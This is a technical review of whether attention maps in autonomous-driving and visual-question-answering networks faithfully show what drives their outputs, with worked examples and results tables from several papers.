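In Cultrera and colleagues' network, attention seems to have helped mainly with turning, though even that is uncertain because the version without attention also lacked the 48 boxes. They write that the improvement is most significant in traffic, because attention helps the network take other vehicles into account, but their results don't support this well. Adding traffic raises the gain by only half a percentage point, and the largest gain is on trips with a single turn. The network also controls only the steering, while the car drives with a constant throttle at about 10 km/h, so it can't brake for other vehicles.

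Their most useful experiment for object-level attention changed how the network scores the boxes. Normally, one layer takes the features of all 48 boxes together and outputs 48 scores. When the researchers made it score each box separately, success on trips with one turn fell from 97% to 47%, and on trips with several turns and traffic from 91% to 39%. Their explanation is that pooled features don't contain a box's position. A layer that always receives the boxes in the same order can learn which place in the list is on the left, which isn't possible if it receives one box at a time. Wang and colleagues' selector also scores each object separately, which may be another reason adding a map of positions helped so much.

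Because the boxes are scored together, each box's features help set the weights of the other 47, so a box can influence the steering while its own weight is close to zero. This makes the map misleading in much the same way as a bypass path would, although it isn't strictly one, because the information passes through the attention weights.

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining autonomous driving with visual attention and end-to-end trainable region proposals*, let the network learn where to place the boxes. They first confirmed the point about position by shuffling the fixed boxes at test time, and the network could no longer steer sensibly. To make the order irrelevant, they added each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates to the input image. They also had to replace standard RoI pooling, which doesn't pass training corrections back to a box's coordinates. They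 used Precise RoI Pooling, which interpolates between grid locations so that a small shift of the box changes the output smoothly and the network can learn where boxes are useful. These boxes have no class names because the network learns them from steering alone.

### Spreading attention over an object's outline

Kim, Moon and colleagues kept the grid but grouped its cells by object. A pre-trained segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on, produces an 18 by 32 grid of feature vectors. A second network outlines individual objects. The system averages the feature vectors inside each outline and assigns the average to all of that object's cells. Since the cells of one car have identical features, the attention layer gives them identical weights, and the attention map highlights the whole car evenly.

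Softmax still runs over cells, so an object's total attention depends partly on its size. If a lorry covers 40 cells and a pedestrian covers 4, and every cell has the same score, both have the same colour on the map, but the lorry gets ten times as much attention in total. Anyone comparing objects has to choose between attention per cell and total attention.

The network predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. With the object-based features, its median error fell from 2.14 to 1.93 metres, or from 0.81 to 0.65 metres if the network also received the car's current speed. The comparison network also lacked segmentation pre-training in its convolutional layers, so the improvement may have little to do with objects. Adding the car's speed reduced the error much more than either change. Speed is another bypass path because it reaches the output without passing through the attention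 layer, so the attention map can't show its influence.

Kim, Moon and colleagues also added up the attention each class received. In a network based on Kim and Canny's design, buildings, road and sky received the most, which fits the earlier observation that such networks attend to a lot of background. In the new network, the top three were the road, the car's own body and pedestrian areas. They take this as evidence that the new network concentrates on what matters for driving. The high attention on lane markings and other cars is plausible. But the visible part of the car's own body looks almost the same in every frame, so it is hard to see how it could help a network decide where to go. The attention on it may well be spurious, and they could easily have tested this by masking that part of the image.

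Kim, Moon and colleagues had twenty people watch the system drive in CARLA. Those who saw attention maps and written explanations trusted it slightly more than those who saw only its behaviour, but trust is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. According to the study's supplement, each condition had ten responses and the evaluators saw "pixel-level attention". The study therefore doesn't show whether people understand object outlines better than blobs, which was the reason for drawing outlines.

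Kim, Moon and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' driving networks as earlier work on instance-level attention, along with a 2018 paper by Jialin Wu and Raymond Mooney on explaining a network's answers to questions about images.

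## Attention over objects in networks that answer questions about images

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about a picture. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that won that year's VQA Challenge. As in the object-level driving networks, a detector finds objects and a small network weights them. Here the weights also depend on the question, so the same picture has a different attention map for each question. In one example, a photograph shows people indoors and the question is "What room are they in?" The network puts most of its attention on the stovetop and answers "kitchen".

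### Detected objects, weighted by the question

Anderson and colleagues call the detection step bottom-up attention, because it depends only on the picture, and the weighting step top-down attention, because it depends on the task. They trained the detector on photographs labelled with 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes. It keeps up to 100 boxes per picture and averages the features in each box into a vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers. A second network turns the question into a vector q. The rest works like this:

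eᵢ = w·f(vᵢ, q)

v̂ = a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ

h = g(q) ∘ r(v̂)

Softmax turns the scores eᵢ into the attention weights aᵢ. The functions f, g and r are small trained layers, and ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element. From h, the network computes a separate score for each of 3,129 possible answers. Because f is not linear, the question can change which object ranks first. Wang and colleagues' driving selector, if it is linear, can't use the whole-image features to change which object ranks first.

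The table shows accuracy in percent on the validation questions of VQA v2, a standard dataset.

| Image features | Yes/no | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no attention | 76.0 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 56.3 |
| 14 by 14 grid | 76.6 | 36.2 | 49.5 | 57.9 |
| 7 by 7 grid | 77.6 | 37.7 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| Detected objects | 80.3 | 42.8 | 55.8 | 63.2 |

Objects help with every type of question, including counting. But the detector was trained on detailed object labels that the grid networks never received, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the objects and how much from those labels.

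Image information reaches the answer only through the attention weights, but the question also reaches it directly through g(q). On the VQA v2 test questions, a network that received only the question still scored 44.3%, compared with 70.3% for Anderson and colleagues' combination of 30 networks. A network with attention could therefore attend to the stovetop and still answer "kitchen" mainly because that is a common answer to questions about rooms.

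### Linking the words of an explanation to objects

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, added written explanations to this design. For a picture of a surfer and the question "What sport is pictured?", their system answers "surfing" and explains that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. Matching colours link words in the explanation to outlined objects in the picture. They presented the paper at a workshop in August 2019.

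The system works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network outlines fewer than 80 objects, from over 3,000 categories. A modified version of Anderson and colleagues' network weights these objects and answers the question. Wu and Mooney train this part first and then freeze it.
2. An explanation network receives the weighted object features, combined with the question and the answer. It writes one word at a time and computes new attention weights over the objects for each word.
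3. For each word, a "source identifier" outputs two numbers between 0 and 1. One scales the information from the sentence so far, and the other scales the information from the image. In training, a word counts as coming from the image if its meaning is close to the category name of an outlined object.
4. The system links a common noun to an object if the noun's image number is above 0.5. It picks the object with the highest attention weight for that word, provided the weight is above 0.2.

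The links therefore show where the explanation network attended while writing, which may not be what determined the answer. The printed formula passes the unweighted average of the object features to the layer that chooses the word. If the code did this, the attention weights would not affect the words. This is probably a notation error, since the text mentions attended features.

Wu and Mooney connect the explanation to the answer with Grad-CAM, which estimates each object's contribution to an output using the output's gradient (how fast the output changes when the object's features change slightly). They compute one list of contributions for the answer and another for a human-written explanation, then use cosine similarity to measure how well the two lists agree. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional.

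Suppose the answer "surfing" has contributions of 0.8 from the surfer, 0.1 from the wave and 0.3 from the board. An explanation with contributions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 has a similarity of 0.99 to the answer. An explanation mostly about the wave, with contributions of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, has a similarity of 0.26. Wu and Mooney train only on explanations that score at least 0.3 and belong to correctly answered questions, which leaves about 15,000 of the 29,000. About 30% of the human explanations score below 0.3. Wu and Mooney acknowledge that some of these may score low because the explanation network hasn't learned to connect the words to the right objects. They also add one minus the similarity to the training loss.

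### Whether the explanations are faithful

With randomly chosen training explanations, the average gradient similarity on test questions was 0.38. Filtering raised it to 0.45, and the extra loss term raised it to 0.56. These gains are weak evidence of faithfulness, because filtering selects for gradient similarity and the loss term directly increases it.

Wu and Mooney's second test is better because it intervenes on the network that answers the question. It uses LIME, which hides 256 random sets of objects and fits a simple model of how much each object matters to the answer. They then compare the most influential objects with the ones linked to words in the explanation. With three influential objects per answer, the score was 0.574 for random training explanations, 0.643 with filtering and 0.678 with the extra loss term. Filtering therefore seems to improve a measure that it doesn't directly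 optimise.

The size of these scores is hard to interpret. For each influential object, the score takes the highest feature similarity to any linked object, then averages these values using the LIME weights. Suppose LIME gives the surfer a weight of 0.6 and the board 0.4, but the explanation links only the wave. If the wave's feature similarity is 0.6 to the surfer and 0.5 to the board, the score is 0.56, even though neither influential object was linked. Wu and Mooney don't report the score for randomly linked objects, which would show how much of the 0.678 comes from similarity between different objects.

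The remaining tests measure plausibility. The full system scored 25.1 on BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with human explanations, compared with 19.5 for the best earlier system. Its highlighted regions were also closer to those chosen by humans, with a distance of 2.52 against 2.64. A version trained on all 29,000 explanations without the faithfulness filter came closer still, at 2.41. This result doesn't necessarily count against the filter, since a faithful map need not look like a human one.

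Crowd workers also judged explanations for 1,000 correctly answered questions. About 70% of the ratings were positive, both for how well the regions supported the answer and for how well the coloured words matched their regions. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such ratings can't show whether the network used those regions.

### Penalising wrong answers that depend on the right object

The explanation system trains only on correct answers. In their follow-up, *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019), Wu and Mooney turned to wrong answers. In one example, a man is eating a banana, but the network answers "hot dog", which was a more frequent answer in training. This wrong answer is most sensitive to the banana. A map made for the correct answer would also highlight the banana, so it would not reveal the mistake.

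For each training question, they first choose six detected objects that should matter. They try three sources: maps of where people looked for the answer, human-written explanations, and the nouns in the question and the correct answer. They then measure the sensitivity S(a, vᵢ) of each answer a to each object i by summing the gradient of the answer's probability over the object's features.

This sum can be small even when the answer depends strongly on the object. Suppose an object has two features with values 2 and 0.5, and the answer's probability rises by 0.3 per unit of the first and falls by 0.3 per unit of the second. The sensitivity is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, but setting both features to zero would lower the probability by 0.45. Wu and Mooney left out the feature values so that the measure would also cover attributes that the object doesn't have in this picture but might have in test pictures.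 Leaving them out makes the measure a poorer guide to the effect of removing the object.

The full loss is

L = L_vqa + λ₁·L_infl + λ₂·L_crit

where L_vqa is the usual loss for wrong answers. The other two terms are

L_infl = min over i in I of Σⱼ max(S(a*, vⱼ) − S(a*, vᵢ), 0)

L_crit = Σₐ w(a)·(S(a, v*) − S(a*, v*))

Here a* is the correct answer, I is the set of six chosen objects and j runs over all other objects. The object that gives the minimum in L_infl is v*. In L_crit, a runs over at most five wrong answers that the network currently ranks above the correct one. The factor w(a) is small for wrong answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

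For the banana picture, suppose the correct answer, "banana", has a sensitivity of 0.30 to the banana and 0.10 to the man, both in the chosen set, and 0.40 to a table outside it. The sensitivity to the banana is 0.10 below that to the table, and the sensitivity to the man is 0.30 below, so L_infl is the smaller gap, 0.10, and v* is the banana. If "hot dog" has a sensitivity of 0.50 to the banana and w is 0.6, L_crit is 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.12. Training reduces both losses by making "banana" more sensitive to the banana and "hot dog" less sensitive to it.

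Wu and Mooney tested this on VQA-CP, a rearranged version of the VQA data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a network that learns to answer "tennis" to every question about sport does badly on the test data.

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues' network | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
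| HINT, an earlier method with human attention maps | 47.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 46.3 |
| Self-critical, nouns from question and answer | 48.5 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 47.3 |
| Self-critical, human attention maps | 49.2 | 71.6 | 10.7 | 47.5 |
| Self-critical, human explanations | 49.5 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 |

The first added term alone gives most of the improvement, bringing accuracy to 47.8%. But nearly all of the gain is on yes/no questions, and accuracy falls slightly on counting questions, which seem to depend most on the objects. Overall accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 questions also falls, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

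They also report that the network gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v* than the correct answer on 19.6% of all test questions, down from 35.5%. Part of this drop is automatic because the network gave fewer wrong answers and the loss penalizes the same sensitivity gap. The drop therefore doesn't establish that accuracy improved because the network used the right objects.

### The same gains from random regions

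Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by giving the training methods the wrong regions. They retrained networks with HINT, which pushes the network's sensitivities towards the human ranking of objects, and with self-critical reasoning. In one control, they inverted the human importance scores, so the least relevant regions scored highest. In two others, they assigned random scores, which were fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the training data in the other. The table shows average accuracy on the VQA-CP test over five runs.

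| Regions used in training | HINT | Self-critical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant according to humans | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The gains of eight to nine points don't depend on correct regions. Significance tests found no difference between the versions. That alone wouldn't prove them equal, but their averages also differ by at most 0.2 points.

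Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer to yes/no questions in training and "yes" in testing, so anything that weakens the network's tendency to answer "no" helps. Self-critical training scored higher on yes/no questions with random regions (74.7%) than with relevant ones (70.3%).

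To check whether regularisation explained the gain, they dropped regions altogether and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. The model reached 48.9% with this loss applied to only 1% of the training questions, which makes regularisation a convincing explanation for most of the gain.

Training with HINT on relevant regions brought the network's sensitivities slightly closer to human importance scores. The correlation between the two was 0.011 without HINT, 0.051 with fixed random regions and 0.102 with relevant ones. This closer match did not make the answers more accurate.

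If a network improves after being trained to use certain objects, that therefore doesn't prove it relies on them. The controls don't prove the opposite either, since a network trained on random regions may still use the relevant objects. Testing this requires intervening on the trained network. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) proposes running it three times, with all objects, only the relevant ones and only the irrelevant ones. If the network relies on the relevant objects, its answer should stay the same in the second run and change in the third. A network that answers "tennis" for every image fails this test because its answer doesn't change in the third run.

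*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that the usual tests are unfair to these training methods, because the detector often misses the relevant objects and the labels mark irrelevant ones. In GQA, another VQA dataset, matching objects by position gives 5.4 relevant objects per question, but matching by content gives only 2.6. Such poor labels would reduce the advantage of correct regions over random ones. Better labels might therefore make such training worthwhile, but they wouldn't change the explanation for the 2019 gains.

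### Influential objects in multimodal models

Multimodal language models of 2025 and 2026 usually receive an image as patch tokens rather than a list of detected objects, so they have no single attention weight per object. Researchers instead look for influential regions by intervention. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) cut the image into small regions and build up a set step by step, preferring regions that make the model's words likely when shown alone and unlikely when removed. This tests both sufficiency and necessity.

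On VQA with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Chen and colleagues' method had an insertion score of 0.782, against 0.751 for the better of two gradient-based methods, and a deletion score of 0.700, against 0.721. Its lead is unsurprising because its search optimises nearly the same quantities that these scores measure. The search takes about 220 seconds per example. Chen and colleagues also measure how much each word's probability changes as image regions appear, to separate words that depend on the image from words that follow from the text.

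Evidence is mixed on how much a model relies on an object's own tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the tokens of a left and a right square did not reliably change the model's answer about their order, but also swapping the surrounding strips of background did. Yet *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that freezing the tokens of the object being asked about partway through the model made the model less confident in its answer. An object's tokens can therefore contribute to the answer even when some of the information about the object is elsewhere.

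Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, go further and report almost no correlation (0.062 in the model CLIP) between a token's effect and its overlap with the target object. This result is hard to interpret because their overlap measure divides the shared area by the combined area of patch and object. A patch entirely inside an object 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. The patch in their main example of a mismatch scores 0.049, so it could lie entirely inside the target.

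*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) returns to the question behind Wu and Mooney's first paper, whether explanations mention the objects that influenced the answer. The researchers used about 5,300 test examples based on roughly 3,400 pictures. In each example, an image editor removed one object from the picture, and they recorded how far the answer probabilities of eight models shifted and whether the explanations mentioned the object. The two were only weakly correlated. On one dataset, the average correlation was 0.30 when the model answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.20 when it reasoned before answering. On the other, it was 0.26 and 0.13.

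Some of that weakness may come from the measurement. For one model, the researchers also had the editor redraw the pictures in 500 examples without removing anything. Redrawing alone produced 36% of the average shift caused by removing an object when the model answered first, and 57% when it reasoned first. The extra noise would lower the correlation for reasoning first, so part of the gap between the two orders may come from noise rather than less faithful explanations.

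Researchers have also returned to training models to point to the right objects. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for drawing correct boxes while it reasons raises its average accuracy across six benchmarks. The paper compares training with and without the reward, the same kind of comparison used to show the gains from the 2019 methods. Rewarding random boxes would test whether the improvement depends on pointing to the right objects.

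## Designing networks so that unattended regions cannot affect the output

An engineer can try to build the network so that regions without attention cannot affect the output, rather than testing the attention map afterwards. The dark parts of the map would then need no testing, but the bright parts still would, because a network can attend to a tree and discard that information later. Causal filtering, by contrast, tests the bright blobs and assumes that nothing outside them matters.

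The driving networks described so far don't have this property. Information gets around their attention weights in several ways:

- The network passes on whole-image features, as Wang and colleagues' policy layer does.
- Some inputs, such as the car's speed, bypass the attention layer.
- Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and later layers can amplify what a small weight lets through.
- The feature vectors contain content from neighbouring parts of the image before the attention layer weights them.

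### How neighbouring pixels leak into a cell

Every ordinary convolutional network mixes neighbouring pixels. Take a row of five pixels, x₁ to x₅, and a layer that replaces each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. After two such layers, the middle cell contains

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄ + x₅

Suppose the attention layer now gives this cell a weight of 1 and all the others 0. The map has one bright cell, over x₃. If every pixel equals 1, the output is 9, but x₃ contributes only 3. The other 6 comes from pixels that look unattended on the map.

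The problem arises because the network mixes the pixels before applying the mask. If it set the other four pixels to zero before the first layer, the middle cell would contain only 3x₃.

In Kim and Canny's network, a cell's bright patch on the map covers less than 2% of the area that the cell draws on. Pixels near the centre of that area usually affect the cell more, as x₃ does here, but this is not guaranteed.

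### The Attentional Bottleneck

Kim and Bansal at Waymo Research tried to close the path through which the whole image can affect the output. They modified ChauffeurNet, a planner that takes top-down drawings of the scene instead of camera frames. Separate images show the roadmap, speed limits, intended route, traffic lights, other road users, and the car's own position and past path. Each image covers 80 by 80 metres at 400 by 400 pixels. In a camera frame, the road and the objects on it occupy neighbouring pixels, so an engineer can't easily route them separately through the network.

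The modified network works like this:

1. A convolutional encoder turns all the images into a 50 by 50 grid with a feature vector fᵢ of 128 numbers in each cell. A cell covers 1.6 by 1.6 metres of ground.
2. Three parallel convolutions examine each cell. One uses the cell alone, and the other two are dilated (or atrous) convolutions, which use nine cells spaced two or four cells apart. From their results, the network computes a score for each cell, and softmax turns the scores into weights aᵢ.
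3. The network multiplies each fᵢ by its weight and attaches a vector vᵢ that encodes the cell's position with sine and cosine waves.
4. A small network g processes each cell, and pooling combines the results into one vector, z = Σᵢ g([aᵢfᵢ ; vᵢ]).
5. A second encoder processes only the dense road context, such as lane geometry. The motion generator attaches z to every cell of this second grid and predicts ten future positions of the car.

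The dilated convolutions reach 6.4 metres in each direction, so a pedestrian's attention weight can depend on a nearby crosswalk. The position vectors preserve information about where things are, which pooling would otherwise discard. They work only because g is non-linear. If g were linear, the position part of the sum would be the same total, Σᵢ vᵢ, for every scene.

Pooling acts as a bottleneck that forces the network to be selective, because it compresses 320,000 numbers into a single vector. Ordinary attention passes on all 2,500 weighted vectors, so the network can be less selective. Kim and Bansal added the second encoder because they found that sending the road layout through the bottleneck too either spread the attention out or reduced accuracy.

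### Entropy as a measure of sparsity

They measure how concentrated a map is by its entropy, S = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ, which Kim and colleagues had penalised in 2018. If all 2,500 cells have the same weight, S = ln 2,500 = 7.8, the highest possible value. If 25 cells share all the weight equally, S = ln 25 = 3.2. Raising e to the power S converts the entropy into an effective number of cells. Twenty-five cells cover 64 square metres, the area of an 8-metre square around a car.

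The other cells can still have weight when the score is low. If the same 25 cells hold 90% of the attention and the remaining 2,475 share 10%, the entropy is 4.0, equivalent to about 55 equally weighted cells. The map would look almost empty outside the bright area, even though that region holds a tenth of the weight. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the bright cells are, so 25 cells on a hedge score the same as 25 on a pedestrian.

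The Attentional Bottleneck has no entropy term in its loss, and the sparsity comes from pooling instead.

### Accuracy, and what the map leaves out

On recorded drives, adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet increased both the average distance from the human driver's path and the distance at the last predicted point. The bottleneck version did slightly better than the original ChauffeurNet on both measures. Its maps were also much sparser than ordinary attention's. The abstract of the journal version, *Towards an Interpretable Deep Driving Network by Attentional Bottleneck* (2021), omits the word "slight" when describing the improvement.

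Kim and Bansal show these results only as bar charts, without exact values. The axis for average error runs from 1.0 to 2.2 pixels. If these are pixels of the input images, each 20 centimetres wide, the whole axis spans 24 centimetres, so the differences between the networks are small in absolute terms. They suggest that the bottleneck may help the network focus on causal factors. But the new network also has a second encoder as large as the first, and this extra capacity could explain a small improvement equally well.

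The dilated convolutions reduced the errors and made the maps sparser, but attention then tended to fall between objects, which makes the maps harder to read. This fits the leakage described above, because a cell between two cars can contain features of both. Adding the position vectors made the maps sparser still and moved attention back onto objects, but slightly reduced accuracy.

The road-context encoder is a path around the attention bottleneck. Lane geometry comes from the roadmap image, which also shows stop signs and crosswalks. If this encoder receives the whole roadmap, the motion generator can respond to a stop sign that gets no attention. Stop signs, crosswalks and road contours are among Kim and Bansal's main examples of what the attention map highlights. The maps are probably more reliable for cars and pedestrians, which are meant to pass through the bottleneck.

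In some of Kim and Bansal's failure cases, the map shows little attention on the oncoming lanes at intersections. They suggest that the driving model may have missed the right cue, or that the attention may fail to explain what the model did. The second explanation is quite possible, since lanes are the kind of information the road-context encoder supplies.

They also removed vehicles from a scene and changed a traffic light, and the attention moved to other cues, such as a stop sign when the vehicles ahead disappeared. These examples show that the map responds to the scene, but not that the planned path depends on what the map highlights. An engineer could test this by deleting the stop sign from only the first encoder's copy of the roadmap, then from only the second's, and comparing how much the path changes.

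### Masking the image before its parts mix

The bottleneck still weights features after a convolutional encoder has mixed them. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) masks the input instead. To measure how much information leaks from masked regions in image classification, it compares applying the same mask late, at the end of a network, with applying it early, at the start.

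One of their tests, Waterbirds, shows birds on artificial backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy measures accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land. In Waterbird200, networks learn 200 species from ordinary photographs, then must recognise them on artificial backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

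| Source of the mask | Where it applies | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbird200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the bird, supplied | Late | 84.0 | 74.8 |
| Outline of the bird, supplied | Early | 97.2 | 88.8 |
| Four parts found by the network | Late | 87.4 | 76.0 |
| Four parts found by the network | Early | 96.4 | 86.1 |

In the first row, the attention map is ideal, with all its weight on the bird. The network still does 13 to 14 points worse than with the same outline applied early, presumably because the background has already influenced the bird's features. These networks are transformers, whose layers mix tokens from across the image, so the gap may differ in a convolutional network.

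The two rows with parts compare PDiscoFormer, an earlier method, with iFAM, the two-stage network that Aniraj and colleagues built on it. iFAM works as follows:

1. A first transformer sees the whole image and divides it into K parts of the object plus the background. It learns to do this from class labels and from rules about what a part should look like, without outlines.
2. iFAM merges the K parts into a binary mask, with sᵢ = 1 for every patch on the object and sᵢ = 0 for the background.
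3. A second transformer receives the original image. In each layer, it adds −∞ to the attention score of any pair of patches in which at least one has sᵢ = 0.
4. The second transformer classifies the image from the remaining patches.

Since e to the power −∞ is zero, softmax gives the removed patches a weight of exactly zero. Suppose three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 3. Without a mask, their weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the mask excludes the third patch, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Later layers cannot amplify the third patch, because none of its information reaches them.

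A binary mask is hard to train through, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged and so produces no gradient. Aniraj and colleagues use the binary mask to compute the output but compute gradients as if the mask were soft, so the classifier's errors can still improve the first stage. They also drop parts at random during training, so that the classifier can't depend on a single part and every part gets some training signal.

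They then removed parts of the design. In MetaShift, the other test in this table, the model classifies pictures as cats or dogs. In the training pictures, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, but all the test pictures are indoors.

| Version | Waterbird200 | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, K = 4 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft masks instead of binary ones | 85.7 | 86.3 |
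| One region, no rules about parts | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| No second stage (late masking) | 76.0 | 75.5 |

Masking early matters far more here than making the mask binary. But the soft masks were already close to 0 or 1, so the small loss in the second row doesn't mean that the leak through ordinary softmax weights is small.

How much masking improves on an unmasked network varies by dataset. The better of two plain transformers with the same pre-training reached 95.8% on the worst Waterbirds group, close to iFAM's best of 97.0%, but only 76.8% on MetaShift and 76.6% on Waterbird200. These tests suit masking because their designers made the background misleading. On a road, the surroundings often help determine the right action, so discarding them could make the driving worse.

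### What the first stage can still pass on

The second stage receives only the patches inside the mask, but the first stage computes that mask from the whole image. Changing a background patch has exactly zero effect on the answer if the mask stays fixed, but if the first stage runs again, the change may alter the mask and, through it, the answer. The toy network with the tree and the lane line had the same two kinds of effect, one with the weights held fixed and one with them recomputed.

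The choice of mask can itself carry information. For example, the first stage of a two-stage driving network could hide the left lane line whenever it detects a pedestrian, and the second stage could learn to brake when that line is missing. The car would then brake because of the pedestrian, even though the map showed a road with no pedestrian on it. A mask over 100 patches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and this signal needs only two of them.

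Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge this risk in earlier methods that train a selector and a classifier together. Their first stage is more constrained because its parts must have plausible shapes and mean the same thing across classes. The third row of the ablation table reports a version without those rules, though it also reduces K from 4 to 1. This version scored 7.8 points lower on MetaShift than the full network at K = 1, which scored 86.9%.

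That comparison measures accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence that the masks don't contain a hidden code for the class. A more direct test would fill every selected patch with grey and check whether the second stage can still predict the class from the mask's shape. Some success would be harmless, because a bird's outline is real evidence of its species. If the second stage still predicted well from shapes that don't resemble the object, the masks would probably contain a code.

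The first stage can also select the wrong things. With K = 8 on MetaShift, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, and worst-group accuracy was only 78.8%. Removing that part at test time raised accuracy to 81.7%, while removing any other part had no effect or lowered it. On chest X-rays, where drainage tubes are a misleading sign of a collapsed lung, removing the part over the centre of the chest raised the worst-group area under the ROC curve from 65.9 to 67.3 but lowered the average from 92.1 to 90.6, so that part also contained useful evidence.

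The same correction did less for PDiscoFormer, which masks late. Its worst-group accuracy on MetaShift rose from 75.5% to 76.8%, and its X-ray score stayed at 48.1. This would be expected from leakage, since deleting a part from the map leaves traces of it in the features of the other parts.

The main practical drawback of iFAM is that it needs a second forward pass, which Aniraj and colleagues suggest shortening by processing only the selected patches. For a car, a mistake in the first stage is a greater concern. If the first stage leaves out a pedestrian, the second stage cannot recover that information, whereas a bypass path might still have carried enough of it for the car to brake.

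### Training attention to match object masks

Supervised attention leaves the leaks open and trains the map to fall on objects that people consider important. Porres and colleagues applied it to CIL++, a driving network that combines three camera views in a four-layer transformer. For each training frame, the CARLA simulator supplies a mask of the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres. They scale the mask so that its values mⱼ sum to one, average the last layer's attention into one weight aⱼ per token, and add this term to the loss, apart from a small constant for numerical stability:

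L_att = Σⱼ mⱼ ln(mⱼ / aⱼ)

If the mask covers two of four tokens, those two each have m = 0.5. Equal attention on all four tokens gives a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Weights of 0.4 on each masked token and 0.1 on each of the others reduce the loss to 0.22, and it reaches zero when the attention matches the mask exactly.

Porres and colleagues compared this with two ways of giving the network a mask as input. They used 14 hours of training data and tested in a town that was not in that data. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

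| Training | Trips completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| CIL++ | 41.3% | 60.5 |
| Mask added as a fourth image channel | 42.0% | 59.3 |
| Image multiplied by the mask | 66.0% | 77.3 |
| Attention loss | 79.3% | 85.7 |
| Attention loss with noisy masks | 71.3% | 80.4 |

With four hours of data, the attention loss raised the share of completed trips from 16% to 65%. With 55 hours of data and harder routes, the share rose only from 70.0% to 73.3%, but the driving score rose from 36.5 to 58.2 because the car committed fewer infractions. These gains are large, although Porres and colleagues repeated the driving three times without repeating the training, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

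Multiplying the image by the mask is a form of early masking, so pixels outside the mask can affect the driving only through the separate network that predicts the mask. This version drove much better than plain CIL++. It gives a stronger guarantee than the attention loss, but its trip completion rate was 13 percentage points lower. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the masked network needs a predicted mask while driving, and errors in that mask make its driving worse.

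The attention loss also produced maps that are much easier to read. In one example, both networks correctly brake for a pedestrian, but only the supervised network's map clearly outlines the objects in the scene. Porres and colleagues present such maps as a step towards explaining the network's actions, but they report no test that removes objects.

Such a test is necessary because the training target doesn't depend on the action. The mask includes every nearby car, whether it is blocking the lane or parked beside it. A network that matched the mask perfectly would produce the same map whether it braked for the pedestrian, for the parked car or for neither. The loss also acts only on the last layer's weights. By that layer, the tokens have already exchanged information, and the car's speed has entered the network separately.

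The better driving doesn't show that attending to the right objects helped, either. Shrestha and colleagues found that training networks to use random image regions improved their answers as much as training them to use the right ones. A similar control for driving would train the network on masks taken from unrelated frames. If the car drove equally well, the improvement would have another cause.

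The same caution applies to other methods that train a network to be interpretable, such as the loss functions in Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In image classification, *AIM* (2025) reports that learned masks improve accuracy on unfamiliar data and localisation, meaning that the highlighted area fits the object more closely. To find out whether a driving network relies on a highlighted pedestrian, an experimenter has to remove the pedestrian from the scene, run the whole network again and see whether it still brakes.

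## Why attention weights and influence come apart

In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested whether attention weights show what a trained text classifier relied on, and drew different conclusions. Their networks weighted words or sentences instead of image regions, but one cause of the mismatch they found between weights and influence also applies to image networks. In vision transformers, a region with a large weight can have little effect for other reasons too.

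### New weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied networks that read a text with a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that run through it in opposite directions. Each word's feature vector can therefore contain information from every other word. An attention layer computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer classifies the result.

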